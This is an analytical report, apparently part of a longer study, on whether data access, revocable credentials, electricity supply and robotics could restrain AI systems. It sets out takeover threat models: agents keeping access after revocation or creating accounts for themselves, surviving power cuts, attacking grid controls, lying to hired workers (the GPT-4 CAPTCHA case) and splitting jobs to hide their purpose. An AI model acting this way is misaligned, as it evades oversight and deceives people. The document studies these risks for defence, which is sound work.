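If a lack of suitable data is the attacker's main obstacle, it makes sense to control who can get that data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. These classify types of pathogen data by how much they would help a model acquire dangerous abilities, and each level has matching technical restrictions. The proposal also covers newly created data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

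In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, explains that it is aimed mainly at specialised models that learn from DNA. The most worrying datasets connect a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, instead proposes putting the tools into tiers and verifying who uses them. The advantage is that a provider can watch how people use a tool on its own servers, but learns very little about how they use a dataset after downloading it.

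Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues note, so controls come too late for much of the existing data. Jaime Yassif of NTI therefore wants to concentrate controls on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. She leaves open whether they should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of biology. In the protein experiments, leaving out certain virus families mostly affected predictions for those families. This gives some support to narrow controls, but it also means they would do little to limit predictions for other families.

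Separate rules for each database may also fail to cover what a model can learn by combining several databases. In a memo published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026), this is an argument for a single federal system of tiered access. The proposed system is meant to open more data safely.

Restrictions could slow legitimate research when speed matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, raises the possibility that the five-level scheme would have restricted early data on the virus. An emergency exception might solve this, but nobody could restrict the data again after the emergency.

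### Why data is a weaker lever than chips

Suppose that 100 laboratories share a stock of chips equally and thieves rob one of them. The thieves get 1% of the chips. If each laboratory instead holds a copy of a dataset, the same robbery gives them all of it. With a 1% chance of a leak at each laboratory every year, and no connection between the leaks, the chance that the dataset gets out within a year is

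1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The figures are invented, but they show why wider access to data is riskier than wider access to chips. After data leaks, the owner can't recall the copies and may never learn how many exist.

Other data can also replace part of what is missing. Maiwald and colleagues further trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. The model then made up 63% of its original deficit on viral proteins, but only 33% on a separate set of tests.

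Synthetic data, which comes from AI models or simulations instead of observation, is another substitute. A model trained on a subject can generate training material for one that wasn't, so withholding a textbook may matter little if another model can explain its contents. Synthetic data probably works best where answers are easy to check. A computer can run a million synthetic programs and discard those that fail, but finding out which plausible claims about a virus are true takes experiments.

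Synthetic data can also mislead whoever relies on it. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they used AI models to write some and compared their classifiers on them. The classifier that did best on this test was disappointing on real documents. Adding it to their filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, which the filter was meant to lower. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology written by another model, expecting this to suppress dangerous knowledge, but the filtered models' test scores often rose. They suspect that the false text taught the models to guess better without teaching them any real biology.

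### Access rights can be revoked

The owner's computer checks an agent's access right each time the agent requests something. If the owner cancels the right, the next check fails, and the agent can no longer get new records or make payments from the account. Synthetic data cannot replace this access, because a simulated bank account contains no money to spend.

An agent can sometimes keep using a service after its owner revokes its access, because many services give each user a temporary pass that other machines accept without checking with the issuer again. If a pass lasts 15 minutes and the agent makes 20 requests a minute, it could make up to 300 more requests. The service can shorten this delay by issuing passes that expire sooner, or avoid it for payments and other risky actions by checking every request with the issuer. An agent with administrator rights is harder to shut out because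 it can create new accounts for itself, and the owner has to find and cancel all of them.

Developers can also limit access to some kinds of knowledge to certain users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, keep it in a separate database, and connect the model to that database only for trusted users. The model's ability to use material supplied at run time is then an advantage, provided the company keeps both the weights and the database on its own servers.

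Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, which can be switched off to remove knowledge of that subject. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Switching off the module then removes most of the model's ability in virology. With four subjects, one training run produces a model that can be used in 16 versions, one for each combination of modules switched on or off. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the method worked about as well as filtering the training data.

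Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate. The switch works only if the provider keeps the weights to itself, because someone who has downloaded all the modules can leave them on.

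### Sharing data among AI systems

Data is non-rival, so a holder who copies it to a competing system loses only the advantage of being the only one to have it. Nobody needs to ration data as they would electricity. Whoever controls access can give it to one system, several, or all of them.

Giving harmless data to every system is an easy way to prevent one from gaining power through exclusive knowledge. It does not make the systems equally powerful, because one with ten times the chips can do much more with the same data. Each additional holder of hazardous data is another possible source of a leak. Withheld data can also easily be shared later, but sharing usually can't be undone. This is a reason to begin with revocable access through a server and hand over copies only if that proves inadequate.

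Some access rights do have to be divided. If several agents at the packing company share a $10,000 purchasing budget, whatever one spends is no longer available to the others.

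## Can the electricity supply restrain an AI system, and could an AI system control it?

Chips stop when their electricity stops, whether their owner bought them legally or smuggled them, and whatever model they are running. But outsiders can rarely stop a large data centre within minutes by cutting its power, because most have backup power and some have their own power stations. Laws let grid operators disconnect large customers in an emergency, but these laws are meant to prevent blackouts, and some encourage data centres to depend less on the grid.

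### How power reaches the chips

A large data centre usually takes its electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid, through a substation at or near the site that lowers the voltage. If the supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly and typically last a few minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. Some sites also have gas turbines that run all the time. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

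Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, has several sources of power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based partly on satellite images, estimates that the site can draw 300 megawatts (MW) from the grid and 198 MW from 12 gas turbines. Its batteries can add about 120 MW until they run down. If the utility cut the grid connection, the turbines could still supply about 40% of the combined grid and turbine capacity.

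The table shows who can interrupt each part of a typical supply. The times are rough and vary between sites.

| Part of the supply | Who can interrupt it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The utility, often on the grid operator's orders | Seconds after the order |
| Substation | Its owner, which may be the utility or the data centre | Seconds |
| Batteries | The data centre's owner | Seconds; otherwise they run down in minutes or hours |
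| Diesel generators | The owner, or fuel suppliers who refuse to deliver | Seconds for the owner, often a day or more for suppliers |
| On-site gas plant | The owner, the gas supplier, or a court | Seconds for the owner, minutes to hours for the supplier, months for a court |

Only the owner can shut down a whole site quickly. Anyone else has to cut off several energy supplies or wait for the fuel to run out. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site running on diesel needs about 25,000 litres an hour, which is most of a road tanker's load. Blocking deliveries would eventually shut the site down, but if it had two days of fuel in its tanks, it could keep running for that long.

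A transmission line failure in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 showed how data centres respond when their grid supply falters. The grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., lost 3.8 gigawatts (GW) of demand, the largest such event in its history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). The local utility, Dominion Energy, had not cut anyone off. It said that "the data centers' own control systems transferred them to backup power", as quoted in *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (The Energy News Beat, 2026).

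Two years earlier, a much briefer fault had caused 60 data centres with a combined demand of 1.5 GW to switch to backup power. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* reports that they failed to switch back automatically and stayed off the grid for hours. A utility that disconnected those sites to stop an AI system would probably have had to wait at least that long for it to stop.

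### What a partial cut leaves running

Colossus 2, a newer site near Colossus 1, has about 946 MW of power for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The number of chips it can run is

K = P / p

where P is the available power and p is the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, 946 MW runs about 473,000 chips. This agrees fairly well with a SpaceX stock-market filing, in which the listed chips add up to at least 440,000, though Cleanview gives roughly 550,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places the site second in the world in November and warns that such power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time.

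The next table shows what would keep running after a partial power cut, based on the earlier estimate of about 50 coding agents per chip for a model like Kimi K2.6.

| Power remaining | Chips running | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 473,000 | 24 million |
| 50% | 237,000 | 12 million |
| 10% | 47,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1% | 4,700 | 240,000 |

Even a 90% cut would leave enough chips for more than 2 million agents. It would badly delay a large training run, but it would not stop a dangerous system that needed only a few thousand copies. The loss of work might also be smaller than the table suggests, because chips can run on less power, and their speed usually falls by a smaller fraction than their power use.

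If a utility halved the supply to a data centre, the operator would choose which chips to keep on. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the Colossus 2 data centre, so the utility could not ensure that such a cut fell on one company's model. A total cut would stop all three companies' systems at the site. Rivals that share a power plant are therefore no more independent than rivals that share a cloud provider.

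Cutting power to the cooling equipment could also stop the chips. They would have to slow down or shut off, probably within minutes, even if their own power supply were intact. The 946 MW does not include cooling. For companies other than the largest cloud providers, Epoch AI normally assumes that the whole site needs up to 1.4 times as much power as the computers, which would be up to about 1,320 MW here.

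### Legal powers to disconnect a data centre

Texas has an unusually explicit law on cutting off large electricity users, *S.B. No. 6* (2025) (SB 6). It covers customers who connect directly to the transmission grid after 31 December 2025. Before they connect, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting their demand. The utility can use the procedure during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that operators must cut customers off. Some critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

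SB 6 also covers backup generators at large new or expanded sites, normally those above 75 MW, if the generators can meet at least half of the site's demand. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can have utilities order these sites either to start their generators or to reduce demand, but only after it has used almost all the reserves available in the market. A data centre with enough generators for all of its demand can comply without switching off any chips.

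Other parts of the law are milder. ERCOT must create a scheme that pays large customers to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. When a new data centre wants to take power directly from an existing power station on the Texas grid, regulators can require the data centre to use less power at certain times. This gives regulators some control over behind-the-meter power, but the clause does not apply to a new private plant that never connects to the grid.

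The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) says that Texas must manage the growth in demand "to prevent reliability risks". During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that SB 6 could prevent this from happening again.

Texas went further in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a grid connection and said that none could proceed until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) justifies the order by noting that ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW of new connections, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of them came from data centres. The audit covers power, water, public subsidies, effects on neighbours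 and ownership, but not which AI systems a site will run.

ERCOT responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on new data centres of 75 MW or more. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits. The state resumed those permits in November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulator plans to discuss them a week later. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. These pauses can delay the growth of AI computing, but they leave existing data centres running.

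Federal regulators have limited what grid operators may do elsewhere in the United States. PJM wanted to register its largest customers and, when power was short, to cut off those that had not arranged matching new generation. On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan, saying the rules for cutting demand intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept the registry. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, PJM cannot for now single out data centres for disconnection before homes and hospitals, and state officials decide the order.

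FERC told six regional grid operators in June to justify or change how they connect large customers, and all six have now proposed changes. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes that the proposals differ most on costs, on when operators may cut a customer's supply, and on whether a project must supply its own power. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM, citing the July accident, has also proposed "ride-through" rules, which would require equipment at large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

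The US energy secretary has emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used them to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. This freed grid power for other customers while the data centres kept running.

In the European Union, a 2017 regulation on grid emergencies requires transmission operators to plan for disconnecting customers. Some disconnections happen automatically when the grid's frequency falls too far, and operators order others. The EU also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year. Ireland requires new data centres to provide generating capacity to support the grid, which may also help them run without it.

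Legislators and regulators made all of these rules to keep the grid reliable and share its costs, not to stop an AI system. If an AI system misbehaved when the grid had plenty of spare electricity, SB 6's emergency powers would not apply. A government might find broader authority in national-security law, but using it for this purpose would be untested, and the data centre's owner could challenge it in court.

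### Is electricity a good lever?

Electricity is as easy to measure as chips are to count, and chips cannot run without it. A utility can cut power to a data centre without knowing anything about its software or needing the cooperation of the company that trained the model. Controls on electricity could therefore work when controls on chips have failed, for instance against a large cluster of smuggled chips.

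Regulators could also use the electricity supply to gather information before an emergency. A new data centre needs permission to connect to the grid, and regulators could require its operator to disclose who will use its chips, which services people depend on, and how to shut the site down safely. Hydro-Québec, Québec's public utility, already treats cryptocurrency mining as a separate use of electricity and can charge customers differently if they don't declare it. Compliance with a similar rule for AI would be harder to check, because the same chips can be used to train a new model one day and to run one that answers hospital staff's questions the next.

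But electricity supply is much less concentrated than chip-making. A data centre can buy gas turbines, solar panels or batteries from many companies. The difference is smaller for power stations large enough to supply a leading AI site. Waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Refusing to sell turbines could become another way to restrict a new site's growth, though it would not affect turbines already running.

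On-site power is probably the more serious objection. In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no utility supply, so no grid operator could have stopped it by cutting its power. Cleanview counted about 59 gas turbines for the site, with a combined capacity of around 1.3 GW, all just across the state border in Mississippi. The company, then called xAI, had turned to its own generators to save time. It built Colossus 1 in four months, while a grid connection can take more than five years in some regions.

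Other developers want to do the same. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in 2025 were AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intended to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Uptime's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that this was still true of the largest proposals in the first half of 2026, while plans that combine the grid with on-site power were becoming more common. These are plans, and many of the projects may never reach full size.

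Private power plants still need fuel and legal permission. The civil-rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, claiming that the company was running the Colossus 2 turbines without the required air-pollution permits. xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and were therefore mobile. On 30 October a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case proceed. The NAACP had asked in May for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The court had not decided on that request by 30 October.

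This case shows that a court could cut the power to a data centre when no grid operator can, but that it might act slowly. The national government may also want the site to stay on. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because Colossus 2 supports national-security work, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). The judge refused, as *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports. The power to shut off a site's electricity does little to restrain an AI system if the people who hold that power depend on the system.

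An AI system's operator could also move its work to another site before or after a power cut. A 500-gigabyte model takes about 40 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second, and a developer can restart a training run elsewhere from its last saved copy. Finding enough chips is harder, because AI companies already compete for compute and few sites could take on work that uses 440,000 chips. Cutting the power would shrink a large system considerably, but the operator could easily keep a few copies running elsewhere.

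Finally, a widespread power cut could do more harm than the AI system. A large data centre often has its own substation, so a utility can disconnect it without cutting off the neighbours. But if officials don't know which sites a system is using, they may have to disconnect many of them, along with the hospital records, payments and emergency services that run there. Cutting power to a whole district would also affect homes, including those of people who use medical equipment and often don't have generators as hospitals do.

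Cutting power quickly could also disturb the grid. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the sudden loss of demand in July disturbed voltages from Washington to Chicago, though it caused no widespread blackout. Operators could reduce demand in stages to protect the grid, but this would give the data centre more time to start its generators and the AI system's users more time to move the system.

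Data centres in orbit would run on their own solar panels, so they would have no grid connection to cut. Google announced in 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. If each satellite could supply 100 kilowatts to its chips, about 9,500 would match Colossus 2. The owner could still turn them off by radio, and governments could refuse launch licences or shut down the ground stations that carry their data. But if the owner lost control of a satellite, nobody could easily reach it to disconnect its power.

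### What AI systems may do on the grid today

Grid companies mostly use AI to forecast electricity demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Control-room staff, helped by conventional automatic controls, still decide which power stations run and which lines to disconnect. Grid companies are also starting to use AI in planning. PJM said in 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on tools to process requests for new connections. An AI system that gives bad advice about those requests could influence who gets power years later, although staff can check its work.

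Software has more freedom with batteries. Battery owners make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Prices in some markets change every five minutes, so owners let programs such as Tesla's Autobidder place bids and control the batteries with little human involvement. These programs are specialised for forecasting and trading, but a general-purpose AI agent could in principle do the same job if someone gave it the necessary access.

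Controlling one battery gives an AI system limited power. A battery that delivers 100 megawatts and stores 200 megawatt-hours could run 50,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each for two hours before it needed recharging, if it were connected directly to them and the cooling had another power source. Normally, though, a battery sells its electricity into a shared grid, and its controller cannot reserve that electricity for a particular data centre. A program that controlled many batteries could do more harm by withholding electricity during a shortage, but market rules and the grid operator's instructions limit this.

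An AI system might also affect the grid through its own electricity use, without controlling any power station or battery, because starting or stopping a large computing job changes a data centre's demand very quickly. Chinese cybersecurity specialists have warned, according to ServerNews, that attackers could disrupt the grid by manipulating AI workloads in cloud data centres. The drop in July was equal to the computing power of about four sites the size of Colossus 2. PJM's grid withstood it, so an attacker would probably need to control a great deal of demand to cause a major blackout. Grid operators can reduce the danger by limiting how fast large sites change their demand.

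### Could an AI system break into the controls?

Power stations and substations use industrial control systems, computers that operate equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built a simulated control system to measure how much of a seven-step attack on it AI agents can complete. In results from March 2026, the best models completed fewer than two steps on average. By May, the Institute had reported that a newer model completed the whole attack in some of its attempts.

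The improvement is worrying, but the simulation was easier than a real attack. It had no staff watching for intruders and trying to remove them. Real power equipment also varies from site to site, and much of it has separate safety devices that shut it down when it leaves its safe range. But many real control systems are old and hard to update, so a model's failure in the simulation would not prove that every power station was safe.

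Disrupting the grid takes much less control than keeping a reliable supply. An AI intruder might cause a blackout by opening the right circuit breakers, but this would also cut power to any of its own copies that had no backup supply. To keep electricity flowing against its owners' wishes, an AI system would have to stop people from switching equipment off by hand and keep fuel deliveries and repairs going. At Colossus 2, that would mean supplying and maintaining dozens of gas turbines.

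## What can an AI system do in the physical world, with and without robots?

Technicians, pipeline crews and truck drivers keep turbines like these running. An AI system that seized the site would need either their cooperation or machines that could do their jobs, which do not exist yet. Most industrial robots repeat a narrow task, and language models that directly control a robot arm fail at nearly all the household tasks researchers have given them. People are still the most capable means an AI system has of acting in the physical world, and it can hire them with little more than an internet connection and a bank account.

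### How many robots are there?

Many machines already accept commands over a network, including door locks, pumps, 3D printers and milling machines. An AI system with the right login can operate them by sending the same commands a control panel sends. But each machine does only one kind of task. A networked lock can open a door, for example, but can't carry anything through it. Vehicles and drones can move goods, though something has to load them. Robots come closest to doing the range of tasks that people do by hand.

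Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are programmable arms. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The federation reported separately that businesses also bought almost 250,000 service robots for work outside manufacturing, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

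Humanoid robots are much rarer. The federation's first count was about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000. The figures differ partly because the federation left out consumer and military models. Denain and Rivière's estimates for all the main types of robot are as follows.

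| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, says many of the robots are not doing productive work. Carmakers, among the earliest customers, are trying out from a few to a few dozen per factory. Bank of America still forecasts 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, more than even a six-month doubling time would produce.

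These totals overstate what an AI system could do with the machines. A welding robot bolted to a factory floor may run the same program for years. An intruder could make it ruin car bodies or injure someone nearby, but could not send it to repair a turbine. More flexible machines are being developed. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* reports that robots that use AI to work independently are becoming more common.

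### Can a language model control a robot?

Connecting a computer to an unfamiliar robot can take people most of a morning. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in which eight of the company's staff who weren't robotics experts tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. One team of four could use Opus 4.1, then the current Claude model, and the other four had only the internet. Both teams first drove their robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write software to steer it. The final task was to make the robot find and retrieve the ball by itself.

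The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage came in connecting to the robot, where the other team believed wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster. Neither team got its robot to retrieve the ball on its own. Because there were only two teams and they worked for one day, chance could explain some of the difference, and people who use Claude every day may be unusually slow without it.

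Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1 alone on the tasks beforehand, and the model could not even connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

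Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly toward home, but could not correct its course as it rolled. People learned to do this by hand with some practice. The tasks on which the model easily beat them were mostly programming tasks that happened to involve a robot, so the result is better evidence of how quickly an AI system could take over unfamiliar equipment than of how well it could use the equipment afterwards.

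*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models with several robot bodies. In one test, the models moved a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement they received new pictures and force readings, but never the objects' coordinates. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many of the others completed none. Adding a pointer that reported the object and distance at any chosen spot raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in judging where objects were.

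Legged robots also need fast reactions, with about 83 adjustments a second to stay balanced. The models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next move. Even with these pauses, no model got a fallen humanoid back on its feet.

The models did much better when a pretrained controller, a separate neural network, handled the details of movement. For the kitchen tasks, the controller was MolmoAct, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. Every model completed far more tasks this way than by moving the arm itself. But on the 40 standard tasks, they all did worse than MolmoAct alone, because they overruled it when it was right. Adding a language model did help on three new tasks that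 MolmoAct never completed alone, where Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts.

In a test on a real robot dog, Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin, wrongly concluded that it was out of the robot's path, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

Testing a language model by itself can therefore badly underestimate what the model could do with a good controller. Withholding controllers would be a weak restriction because they are files that anyone can copy. Berman and colleagues note that walking controllers are widely available for most commercial quadrupeds.

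### Laboratories and hired people

Laboratories suit today's AI systems better than kitchens do. Samples sit in standard plates at known positions, and an arm fixed to a bench stays stable while a slow model decides what to do. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Coscientist, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with web search, a tool for running code and a robot that dispenses liquids. When asked to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction, Coscientist looked up the procedures, chose the ingredients, wrote the robot's instructions and made the intended products. When one of its instructions failed, it read the equipment's manual and corrected the mistake. People moved the plates between machines by hand but made none of the decisions.

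Those people did Coscientist's physical work, and an AI system can use people in this way for almost any physical job. Anthropic had earlier put Claude in charge of a small shop in its office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers by text message, while staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. But the staff did fill the shelves, and the failures were in business judgement, so better models may not repeat them.

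An AI system could also deceive the people it hires. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers gave the model considerable help, so it did not hire the worker on its own, but its lie worked on someone who was already suspicious.

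A worker may refuse a job that looks dangerous or criminal. An AI agent could avoid this by dividing the job so that no worker sees all of it. One workshop might make a casing, another a circuit board, and a courier might take both to a technician who believes he is assembling a prototype. Ordinary companies also divide work this way, so the harmful version is hard to recognise.

Hiring 1,000 people for 40 hours a week at $30 an hour costs $1.2 million a week, and an employer normally needs a bank account, contracts and a legal identity. An AI system without robots is therefore limited mainly by its access rights, which banks and employers can revoke.

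### Could an AI system do without human labour?

Many people doubt that an AI system could ever get rid of humans and keep running for long. Its chips need electricity, power stations need fuel and repairs, and spare parts come from factories that need workers of their own. A system able to plan that far ahead would therefore have a strong reason not to kill those workers or drive them away.

How soon it would stop depends on which supply failed first. A site that relied on diesel deliveries might last a few days. Gas turbines could run for longer if the pipeline held its pressure, but would eventually break down. If 8% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about eight years. An isolated site with solar panels and a large store of spare parts might therefore keep running for years without people, though it could not grow. Chips would be the hardest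 thing to replace, since making them takes ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and the many specialists who run both.

Robots could in principle take over this work, but someone would first have to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Agility Robotics' factory, their benchmark, makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year and plans to employ 500 people.

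An AI system's dependence on human labour is a good safeguard against a sudden attempt to replace humanity. It offers no protection if the system plans badly, because the system might cause a disaster and then stop running. It also wouldn't prevent an AI system from gaining power while keeping people at work. Dictators depend on the labour of the people they rule, but this rarely brings them down, because no single worker can withhold enough of it and organising the others is dangerous. Power station staff might not know that an AI system was giving the orders, and even if they did, most would probably keep coming to work, especially if they were still paid and hospitals depended on them.

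### Robots that build robots

Human labour would matter less if robots could make and repair more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that very capable AI could lead to this in three phases. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the same three phases, the case for weekly doubling, and the limits that natural resources would set.

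If a stock of robots starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it has grown to

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the second phase begins with 1 million robots that can do most manual work, Davidson and Hadshar's rate of one doubling a year would bring the total to about 1 billion ten years later. They expect growth to speed up as the technology improves. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the same ten doublings would take six and a half years. By comparison, there are 5 million industrial robots today, and their number is growing by 9% a year. At that rate, it doubles every eight years and would take about 61 years to reach 1 billion.

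The incentive to build the robots could be very strong. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that someone would otherwise be paid to work every hour of the day and night. In a job that needs only 40 hours a week, the robot would take 25 weeks to pay for itself, and repairs, electricity and supervision would lengthen that further, but few investments pay back within even a year.

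Manufacturers have sometimes grown faster than Davidson and Hadshar's rate. During the Second World War, growth in American production reached a factor of 2.8 a year for fighter planes and about 4.5 for tanks, according to Denain and Rivière. But those factories could draw workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy. In an industrial explosion, the mines, power stations and chip factories would all have to double along with the robots, and the slowest would limit overall growth, since extra robot legs are useless without chips to control them.

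Precision gears are likely to run short first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other product used reducers. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in Western countries. In a scenario where demand for capable robots soars at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people still run the factories and leave out robots building robots, so their estimate covers the years before Davidson and Hadshar's second phase and does not contradict it.

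AI systems' dependence on people would weaken gradually. Robots that could replace failed servers and service turbines would remove the most urgent need for human help, and a few thousand might be enough for one large site. Replacing the people who make chips would take much longer. During the first phase, people would still do all the manual work and could in theory stop, but they would be following an AI system's instructions and might understand less and less of what they were building. Whoever reached the second phase first could outgrow every competitor, which could undermine any plan to have AI systems hold one another in check.

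### Which restrictions on actuators are practicable?

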